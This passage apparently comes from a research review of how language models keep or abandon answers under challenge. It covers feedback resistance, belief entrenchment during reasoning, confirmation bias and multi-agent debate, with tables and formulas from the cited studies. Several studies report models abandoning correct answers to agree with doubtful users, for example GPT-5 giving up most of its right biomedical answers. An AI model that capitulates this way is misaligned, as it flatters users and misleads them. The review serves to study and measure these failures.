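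*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how much more readily models attributed positive features to the option they had chosen. The difference was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3-235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1, where 0 means no bias. Fine-tuning brought all four close to zero. Some training examples required the model to judge options by the stated facts, and others evaluated the same features in both chosen and rejected options. Training on the second kind alone did not reduce the difference. A model could have this bias and still change its answer, and Gemma's extra confidence didn't require it to misremember any features.

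These studies make it likely that ownership contributes to the effect, but they don't show that it is the only cause. A wrong draft makes a model's later solutions worse even when another model wrote it, but a draft also gives the model an approach to copy. A single-letter answer gives it no approach to copy, which may be why the answer's influence depends so much on who gave it.

### When the next question is a different one

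A model's earlier answer can also affect its answer to a different question, one it hasn't answered before. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open-weight models with up to 73 billion parameters on pairs of yes/no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". The models answered as if taking an opinion survey. Armstrong inserted Yes or No as the model's first answer and measured the effect on its second.

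In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. But a first Yes often made a second Yes less likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made a second Yes more likely in only 19% of pairs. Some of this could be ordinary consistency, since someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby.

However, consistency between the questions can't explain all of the effect. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 12% of question pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, but in 81% of the same pairs when it described a helpful assistant. Armstrong also compared three models before and after training to follow instructions. The share of question pairs with a positive effect fell in all three, for example from 93% to 48% in Mistral 7B.

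Armstrong then looked for the source of the effect in the models' activations. The difference between the activations after a Yes and after a No pointed in a similar direction whatever the question was about. Neutralising this direction across a range of layers removed at least 83% of the effect in every model, while neutralising a random direction removed little in most of them. The models seem to represent having answered Yes in a similar way across questions, but whether this makes another Yes more or less likely depends on the question, the training and the prompt.

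The same direction also affects answers to questions asked alone. Armstrong limited this damage by leaving the first token of the text untouched. With that change, 16 of the 19 instruction-trained models kept at least 90% of those answers, but Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60%. Armstrong never tested a first answer attributed to anyone else, so any Yes in the conversation may produce the effect, not only the model's own.

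## Resistance to corrections that are right

Kumaran and colleagues invented an adviser that gave no reasons for its answers, yet their models gave its objections too much weight. A good explanation should influence a model more than a bare objection, so a model that ignores a true and well-explained correction is more clearly over-stubborn. Such cases are hard to identify, though, because a model may also keep a wrong answer when it has no better one.

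### Instructions to accept a false fact

*RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024), an early benchmark, used false corrections. It gave seven models "refuting instructions", which contradict a model's answer and tell it to use another. In one example, the user asks about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, then tells the model to accept that he is a Syrian citizen. The user then repeats the question or asks a related one, such as which currency his country uses. Other instructions told the model to translate a word in a particular way or change an email. GPT-4 judged whether each model's immediate reply accepted the instruction.

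| Model | Accepted a false fact | Accepted a change to an email |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 98.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 83.0% | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.0% | 84% |
| Alpaca 7B | 64.0% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 6.5% | 92% |

Yan and colleagues concluded that all the models were stubborn to some degree, especially ChatGPT and Mistral. But those two accepted most changes to emails, where no fact was at stake. A model that tells the user DiCaprio is American is being firm rather than stubborn, and one that answers "Syria" may just be doing what the user asked, as it would in a game. The scores don't show how these models would have treated a true correction, which is different from an instruction to use a false fact.

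ChatGPT and Mistral often began their refusals with "Sorry, but". Yan and colleagues conjectured that preference training had taught the models to turn down harmful requests this way. In the harmlessness part of a public preference dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 4,336 of 42,537 preferred replies and in 3,149 of the rejected ones, a difference of only about three percentage points. The dataset also comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 2 accepted more false facts than any other model tested. Testing the conjecture would require training the same model with and without such examples, which they did not do.

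Some of the apparent stubbornness was forgetting. Llama 2 7B gave the instructed answer 65.5% of the time just after the instruction, but only 11% after three unrelated exchanges. Yan and colleagues added a small program that found the relevant instruction, placed it directly before the new question and asked the model to repeat it. In conversations with several instructions, this raised the share of instructions Mistral followed from 12.9% to 74.2%. Most of the gain came from moving the instruction, so even Mistral's resistance depended heavily on where the instruction was in the context.

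### Ten attempts with feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied answers that were wrong. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with the question and all earlier attempts and feedback in its context. The loop stops when the solver answers correctly or after ten rounds. A question stays solved once the solver gets it right, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

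There were three levels of feedback. The simplest told the solver only that its answer was incorrect. For the second, the solver itself received the correct answer, along with a worked solution if the dataset had one, and explained where the attempt had gone wrong. For the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote this explanation from the same information. A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever the feedback revealed it, so the solver still had to work it out.

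The solvers, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all made use of feedback. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, Maverick solved about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong and 73.3% when given explanations from GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, its scores were 85.9% and 96.5%. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. With the best feedback, even the strongest solvers ended 15 to 25 percentage points below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy on AIME, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

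The target accuracy is what an ideal model would achieve if it used all the feedback it received. The paper defines it only in words, but refers for the calculation to its analysis of why problems stayed unsolved. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted those failures into feedback resistance (the solver did not use clear and accurate feedback), poor feedback, and other causes. The natural reading is that an ideal model would have solved every problem in the first group, which gives

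T = A + (1 − A) × R

Here T is the target accuracy, A is the solver's final accuracy, and R is the share of its unsolved problems that o4-mini attributed to feedback resistance. If a solver reached 80% accuracy and 62.8% of its unsolved problems were attributed to resistance, its target accuracy would be 92.6%. The next table gives R for the two versions of Claude.

| Dataset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
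|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 64.6% | 62.8% |

If this reading is right, the shortfall and the share of resistance are not separate pieces of evidence. On AIME, where o4-mini labelled every failure as resistance, the target is 100%, so the shortfall is the proportion of problems left unsolved. The set has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is only about five to seven problems.

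### Inability or resistance

Since the feedback withheld the final answer, a model could accept that its answer was wrong, try to follow the advice, and still fail. This probably happened when models had to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback could include all the intermediate products, leaving only the final sum, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy. Poor skill at base-16 arithmetic explains this at least as well as attachment to an earlier answer. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude became almost perfect after feedback.

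The labels don't reliably separate the two explanations. The instructions gave o4-mini six categories, including one for problems that were "too complicated" for the solver, but the paper reports only three and doesn't explain where it counted the "too complicated" cases. According to the instructions, o4-mini also saw only the first five rounds. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time, which suggests it applied the categories well but doesn't show that a person or a model can tell from a transcript whether a solver was able to follow the advice.

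One of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution (also known as the Green Revolution), citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug's work. Scout was then told to find out which crop was "actually the catalyst", but the feedback included no fact against wheat and no alternative crop. Scout answered wheat again. o4-mini's instructions were to count feedback too vague to help as wrong feedback, so this case arguably belongs in that category.

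Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of resistance. On a four-option question, a solver that rules out each option marked wrong will reach the right answer by the fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. But when told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick failed about 14% of the GPQA questions after all its attempts. Unless it failed to give a valid option, it must have repeated options already marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. Withholding the right answer can't explain this repetition, because the rejected options were in the context.

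Whether even this counts as over-stubbornness depends on how far the solver should have trusted the feedback. The feedback was always right that the answer was wrong, but the solver was not told in its prompt that the source of the feedback had the correct answer. To the solver, the simplest grade of feedback looked the same as the unsupported objections in other studies, where changing an answer in response would count as capitulation. Telling the solver how reliable the source was, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their adviser, would remove this ambiguity.

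### Possible causes and a partial remedy

Jiang and colleagues looked for properties of the model or the question that would predict failure, and say they ruled out several. On five-digit multiplication, the two Llama 4 models' confidence in their first answer did not predict their final accuracy or how much they improved. Confidence was measured as the average probability of the tokens in the reply, which also depends on how predictable the wording is. Other datasets showed more of a relationship. On GPQA, for example, Llama 4 Scout improved most when its confidence was moderate.

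Familiarity with the subject did not matter consistently either. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on trivia questions was not consistently related to the number of Wikipedia views for their subjects. Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication, so harder problems did not always produce more resistance to correction. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, all three failed on only two. The overlap was greater on AIME, at 5 of 14, which suggests that difficulty played a larger part there.

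These are correlations in a few models, so they weaken simple explanations but don't rule them out. Confidence could matter only for some kinds of questions, and several weak causes could act together.

Forbidding repeated answers was the most effective remedy. Making token choices more random with each round had little effect on its own, because the new answers were often wrong too. Jiang and colleagues then had Scout and Maverick generate 25 answers in each round, discarded those that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target.

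The gain shows that repetition caused some of the failures, but not that the models made better use of the explanations, since crossing off failed options raises accuracy on multiple-choice questions even without an explanation. The failures that remained on four-option questions are more informative, because once a model has tried all three wrong options, any new answer must be right. The method can then keep failing only if each of the 25 samples either repeats a rejected option or contains no valid option.

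All five solvers date from April 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so the size of the shortfall is out of date. The test with four options would still work on a newer model, because it doesn't require judging why the model failed.

### Confidence and the defence of an answer

How readily a model should defer to a user depends partly on the task. Whatever the right level is, *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* argues, a model should not defer more often when it is more confident in its answer. It calls a model that meets this condition belief-consistent. In symbols,

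P(keep | c₁) ≥ P(keep | c₂) whenever c₁ > c₂

where P(keep | c) is the probability that the model keeps an answer in which its confidence is c. Bayes' rule supports this condition when the challenge is equally strong in both cases. The same evidence lowers both confidences but leaves the higher one higher.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the same property under the name deference-consistency. They asked seven models questions on code, general facts, science and school mathematics, then replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". Separately, they estimated the model's confidence in its first answer in one of two ways. They either asked the model whether the answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of the two replies, or, for open models only, asked the original question 100 more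 times and counted how often the model repeated its first answer.

They sorted the answers into ten groups of increasing confidence and calculated how often the model kept its answer in each group. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two. When no groups are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of groups, and d is the difference between a group's rank by confidence and its rank by how often the model kept its answers. A score of +1 means the model kept its answers more often with every step up in confidence, and −1 means the reverse.

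| Model | Confidence from true/false | Confidence from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

All the averages are positive, but some results on single datasets are negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17 on the science questions, so it was slightly more likely to give up the answers it was more confident in. Llama scored −0.89 on the general facts by the first measure of confidence and +0.64 by the second, although its behaviour under challenge was the same in both calculations. A low score can therefore mean a model defends the wrong answers, or that the researchers have measured something other than the confidence that guides its behaviour. Pal and colleagues think both are probably true.

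A high score means a model keeps its answers more often when it is more confident in them, but it doesn't show whether the model is too stubborn overall. The correlation uses only ranks, so a model that keeps 90% of its least confident answers and 99% of its most confident ones can score +1, and so can a model that gives up nearly all of its answers.

Asking the three open models to state their confidence at the end of their first reply raised the score based on repeated answers by 0.19 on average, but the true/false score by only 0.01. Telling the models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the others raised the two scores by 0.12 and 0.06, respectively.

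### Are wrong answers harder to dislodge?

If models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, then under belief-consistency their wrong answers should be easier to change. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree on whether they are.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, gave ten models 1,000 biomedical research questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. o4-mini then wrote four objections to each answer, whether it was right or wrong. They began with mild confusion, went on to a reassertion or misconception and a personal anecdote, and ended with open scepticism. The researchers compared how many right and wrong answers survived all four, using what they call the Sticky Incorrect Ratio:

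SIR = (share of wrong answers kept) / (share of right answers kept)

GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, so it kept wrong answers about 2.7 times as often as right ones (31.6% versus 11.6%). This ratio ranged from 1.8 to 5.1 for the OpenAI models and from 1.1 to 1.9 for the Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.7, which means it kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

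A large ratio doesn't always mean a large difference. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio because it kept only 2.5% of its right answers, compared with about 13% of its wrong ones. That difference was roughly 10 percentage points, half of GPT-5's. Both models gave up most of their answers, right or wrong, and their main failure in this test was capitulation.

Kim and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, which further complicates the result. A user's doubt gives a model little reason to drop an answer that already expresses doubt. If many of these answers were wrong, they would raise the ratio even if the models kept a wrong "yes" no more often than a right one. Separate ratios for each of the three answers would show how large this effect is.

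Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found the opposite pattern. They asked six models questions with known answers, first without a hint and then in a new prompt that suggested a wrong option, either as the user's own guess or as a Stanford professor's view. The suggested option always differed from the model's first answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, adopted the user's guess on 17.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 45.3% of those it had answered wrongly. Feng and colleagues describe the higher rate for wrong answers as consistent, and it appears in 23 of their 24 comparisons. The exception is GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning and the professor's suggestion.

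Differences between the models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested o3-mini. In the medical test, it was among the OpenAI models with ratios of at least 1.8. In the other test, with step-by-step reasoning, it followed the user's wrong guess on 1.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 7.0% of those it had first answered wrongly.

A more important difference is whether the prompt showed the model the answer being challenged. Kim and colleagues challenged an answer that was visible in the conversation and asked the model to be "consistent" in later replies (the Claude models received different instructions). Feng and colleagues put their suggestion in the same prompt as the question, and the model never saw its original answer. Their main test therefore measures how easily a hint sways a model that has not yet answered, rather than how firmly it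 defends an answer. A smaller test in the same paper asked "Are you sure?" after the model answered, but the paper does not report the results separately for right and wrong answers.

The two studies also count different events. In the medical test, any move between yes, no and maybe counts as giving up an answer. In the other study, only a move to the suggested option counts, and that option is always wrong. A model that was wrong at first and follows the suggestion only replaces one wrong answer with another, so the higher rate is not evidence that wrong answers are easier to correct.

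The results are compatible, because a model can be easy to mislead on questions it doesn't know well and still keep some wrong answers once it has given them. Kim and colleagues' test doesn't measure openness to correction either, since their objections didn't supply a verified right answer. The Claude models' replies were also limited to 300 tokens, and *Room to Reconsider* found that short replies can make it harder to distinguish resisting pressure from being open to correction.

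Feng and colleagues suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence, but they did not measure confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) offers some support, since models with lower stated confidence at the start gave way sooner under repeated persuasion. But in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the confidence of reasoning models had almost no correlation with whether they were right (r = 0.07). If confidence governs how firmly such a model defends its answers, the model should defend its wrong answers about as firmly as its right ones.

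This evidence does not establish a general rule that models hold on to wrong answers more than right ones. Given the same short challenge in Saadat and Nemzer's test, GPT-5.2 abandoned right answers at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern. A direct test would give one model true and false corrections that appear equally good, on questions of similar difficulty, and would let the model see its first answer in only some of the trials.

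## Reasoning that strengthens the starting opinion

A model's opinion can also grow stronger when nobody challenges it, because the arguments it writes while reasoning become part of its context. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured what they call belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to push an opinion further in the direction it already leaned. Their measure doesn't require knowing the right answer.

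### Why the direction of a change should be unpredictable

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and can foresee that more thought will raise it to 0.8. It then already has reason to believe the claim more strongly, and should say 0.8 now. A reasoner that uses evidence properly can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to move in a particular direction on average. This follows from the rules of probability. If H is the claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

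P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the possible later opinions, weighted by their probabilities, and it equals the present opinion. For example, a belief of 0.7 might be equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.5. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

To test for the property, He and colleagues compared a model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted the line

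Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + ε

Here b is the prior belief, meaning the probability before the reasoning, Δb is the change in that belief, β₀ is a constant, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the prior belief doesn't help predict which way the belief will move. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which is entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the model gave up its starting opinions too readily.

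As a small case, take three questions on which priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the priors differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The slope is

β₁ = [(−0.3)(−0.1) + (0)(0) + (0.3)(0.1)] / [(−0.3)² + 0² + 0.3²] = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3

A score of zero doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. A model that raised every probability by 0.1 would also have a slope of zero, although anyone could predict its changes.

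### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket and concerned events whose outcomes the models could not have learned in training. The questions about values came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The third set came from OpenReview, a site that publishes peer reviews, and the models had to accept or reject a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference.

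The models reasoned step by step under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to consider that they might be wrong, and a prompt to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The table shows the average slope across the six models, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Questions | No instructions | Told to doubt their belief | Told to argue for their belief |
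|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| OpenReview | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. All three exceptions came from paper reviews with the prompt to argue for the existing belief, which was meant to increase entrenchment. The paper's overall average for OpenReview, 0.086, is the average of the scores' absolute values, and the average with signs included is 0.057. Telling models to doubt themselves made little difference outside forecasting.

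These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can compound over many steps. If the average forecasting slope of 0.037 held at every step, two beliefs that began at 0.4 and 0.6 would be about 0.29 apart after ten steps. At a slope of 0.10, typical of r/ChangeMyView, they would be about 0.52 apart.

DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other models. It was also the only one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but one model isn't enough to show that this training caused the difference.

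He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In forecasting, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero, in either direction, tended to be less accurate. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. A model can lose accuracy this way even when it favors the more likely outcome. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.33.

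He and colleagues describe the link as causal. They controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt, but their evidence is still a correlation among a few dozen combinations. They acknowledge that they did not show a link for OpenReview, perhaps because decisions to accept papers are noisy.

### What the slope leaves open

The slope describes a whole set of questions, so it can't show whether any single change was justified. For example, a forecast may have risen from 0.8 to 0.9 because the model recalled a relevant fact.

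Even the overall positive slope can come from a poorly calibrated prior as well as from motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner builds a case for the answer it already favours. Suppose that claims a model first rates at 0.8 turn out to be true 90% of the time, and those it rates at 0.2 only 10% of the time. Its first guesses are too cautious, and good reasoning should move them to 0.9 and 0.1, as in the small case above. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024), a theoretical paper on how researchers learn, makes a related point. A Bayesian who starts from a wrong model of the world expects its own beliefs to be a martingale, but an outsider who uses all the information correctly does not expect this of those beliefs.

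In the forecasting results, steeper slopes went with worse accuracy. Correcting first guesses that were too cautious should improve accuracy, so caution probably doesn't explain the whole slope. But reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of the movement was probably sound. r/ChangeMyView has no known answers, so we can't tell how much of the movement there was sound.

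The beliefs are estimates by GPT-4o, which was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", starting with a probability before the first step. The score may therefore reflect how much the reasoning changes GPT-4o's own estimate, and not only how confident the tested model was. Two people who rated about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were also outside observers judging the same text.

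Random errors in these estimates would push the slope down. If one estimate is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that, with enough data, the measured slope for a perfectly rational reasoner approaches

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement errors and V is the variance of the true beliefs. If errors at successive steps are independent, the positive slopes that He and colleagues found are underestimates. But GPT-4o filled in all the probabilities for a piece of reasoning at once, so its errors may well be related.

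### One-sided reasoning

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examined what models write when they already favour an answer. The study gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and treated the probabilities each model gave the options before reasoning as its prior belief. When Mistral 7B strongly favoured one option on common-sense questions, its reasoning was shorter, gave less justification for rejecting the other options, and more often supported the original choice. Reasoning tended not to correct wrong answers that started with high confidence.

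Easy questions could produce some of this pattern, since they need little explanation and the first answer is usually right. Wan and colleagues therefore gave models reasoning that another model had written in support of a different answer. When OLMo 2 7B was given Mistral's reasoning on one set of common-sense questions, it adopted the answer that reasoning supported in 78% of cases where its own belief was weak and 50% where it was strong. Bayes' rule also predicts that a model with a stronger prior belief will switch less often, so the result shows that prior beliefs affect how a model uses an argument, but it doesn't show that the effect is too large.

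In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked two Qwen3 models for a direct answer and for an answer after full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning ended in the same wrong answer 26 to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of these repeats are unavoidable, because a question with two options has only one wrong answer, and a model that lacks a fact will lack it both times. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning with a wrong first step usually ended in a wrong answer, and the same caution applies to that result.

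Models don't always favour their earliest view. When Qwen3-8B had changed its answer partway through its reasoning, Shen and Yao asked it to choose between the earlier and the final answer without saying which was which. It picked the final answer over 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it picked that answer 0% of the time on one dataset and 6.7% on another. A preference for the final answer favours the first view only if the reasoning never moves away from it.

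### Does more reasoning mean more entrenchment?

Longer reasoning gives a model more room to build a one-sided case. Kang and colleagues found that rechecks, which mostly confirmed the model's earlier answer, took up 17 to 48% of the reasoning. But experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model do not show a simple rise in confirmation bias when reasoning is on.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found that it could almost disappear. They wrote conversations about invented things, with general rules that had exceptions, and revealed one fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether a certain conclusion still held. They calculated

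bias gap = (accuracy when a fact supports the model's current answer) − (accuracy when a fact defeats it)

Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67 with thinking off and 0.01 with it on. GPT-5.1, tested as a standard model without extended reasoning, had the largest gap, 0.94, and responded correctly to only 3.5% of the facts that defeated its answer. But reasoning did not reliably remove the gap. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had no gap on problems about categories and their members but a gap of 0.67 on problems with default rules.

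A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 1, so this measure can't distinguish a preference for supporting evidence from a failure to change answers. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3% of the time. In ordinary life a weakened conclusion can still be probable, but here the stated rules determined the answer.

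Reasoning had a different effect when models chose what evidence to collect. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a task in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to test it. If the player suspects "even numbers", for example, testing 2, 4, 8 fits the guess, while testing 1, 3, 5 goes against it. The study measured

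I:C = (tests that conflict with the current guess) / (tests that fit it)

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its choice of tests became more one-sided, with its ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. But a low ratio isn't always a mistake, because a test that fits the guess can still disprove it if the true rule is narrower.

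Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on research with people. One told the model to reverse some property of its previous test, and the other asked it to guess the hidden rule and its opposite together. Across the six models with thinking on, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

### Arguments a model writes and evidence it receives

A model can entrench its opinion through the arguments it chooses, even if it weighs each one correctly. Belief entrenchment is therefore compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 12B barely overweighted advice that agreed with its hidden first answer. Gemma only had to weigh advice it was given, whereas the models that He and colleagues tested had to produce their own arguments.

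Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and then writes three independent arguments for it, each 1.5 times as likely to be available if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 0.84. This calculation doesn't account for the model having looked for arguments on only one side, even though it gives no single argument too much weight.

Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment when models received new evidence from outside. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments in areas such as protein design and received real measurements after each round. The slope was negative at every step, even after a correction for measurement error, and beliefs moved roughly three times as much after the first results as after later ones. This suggests that the models overreacted to new data, but overconfident priors could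 also produce a negative slope, just as cautious priors can produce a positive one.

Whether the evidence comes from outside or from a model's own arguments doesn't fully explain when models change their answers. Sadhu and colleagues also gave models outside facts, but most models still failed to withdraw many of the conclusions those facts defeated. One difference is that these models had to use a set of rules to work out what each fact implied, while Kumaran and colleagues' adviser named an answer. Another is that the models' earlier answers were part of the conversation, and seeing its earlier answer also made Gemma much less likely to switch when the adviser disagreed.

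## Degeneration of thought and debate as a remedy

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) described a problem with self-reflection, a procedure in which a model answers, criticises its own answer and revises it, usually several times. Once the model has become confident in an answer, it can't produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even when the answer is wrong. They called this degeneration of thought and proposed debate as a remedy, because another agent might supply the arguments that a model leaves out when its own reasoning keeps returning to its first answer.

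They suggest three causes: the model has learned distorted ways of thinking from its training text, it resists change, and it gets no outside feedback. The second nearly restates the problem, while the third points most directly to a remedy.

To measure the failure, they made models reflect or debate for five rounds and marked by hand whether each answer disagreed with the one before. Few answers did under self-reflection. The difference between reflection and debate is hard to interpret because the debaters were told to disagree. As in other tests of self-correction without outside help, a low rate of change may also mean that the models lacked the knowledge to correct their answers.

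*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured something similar in small models that write code. Models that saw their own failed program often wrote a nearly identical one. Explaining the failure in words first cut these near-copies by roughly a third. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.1 percentage points lower with this method than when it tried again without seeing the failed program. Fresh attempts are therefore a simpler alternative to debate.

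### Two sides and a judge

In most versions of multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. Liang and colleagues used something closer to a formal debate, usually with the same model in all three roles:

1. A shared prompt states the question and tells the debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer.
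2. The affirmative side gives its answer and its reasons.
3. The negative side reads them. Its prompt tells it to disagree and to give its own answer and reasons.
4. The judge decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. If it has, the debate stops early.
5. Otherwise both sides speak again, with the whole debate in their context. If the judge has accepted no solution after three rounds, it must extract a final answer from the transcript.

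A debate usually ends with a judge's decision, a majority vote or an undisputed consensus, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025).

One of the test puzzles asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The model divided one circumference by the other and answered three, and on reflection it expressed confidence in that answer. In the debate, the negative side correctly objected that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which makes four. If the small radius is r, the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr, and each turn covers 2πr.

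### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

Liang and colleagues chose two test sets on which the obvious answer is usually wrong. The first has 1,000 Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate into English, such as one that uses "eating up" an enemy division to mean destroying it. Professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Method | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous grammar, no context | Ambiguous grammar, with context |
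|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5 with self-reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

GPT-3.5 with debate scored higher than GPT-4 in all three columns, but by a large margin only on ambiguous words. Self-reflection also brought GPT-3.5 level with GPT-4 on those words, so the model could sometimes improve by reflecting.

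The second set has 200 arithmetic puzzles like the one about the circles. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of them directly, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 solved 51.0% without debate. On these puzzles, debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and self-reflection 1.83 times as many.

Liang and colleagues tried four instructions for how much the debaters should disagree, ranging from full consensus on every point to no consensus at all. Good translations of the ambiguous words required some disagreement, but the no-consensus instruction, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, did not give the best ones. They speculate that debaters who are never allowed to agree end up trying to win. Most debates ended after one round, with an answer, an objection and a verdict, and forcing them to continue made the translations worse.

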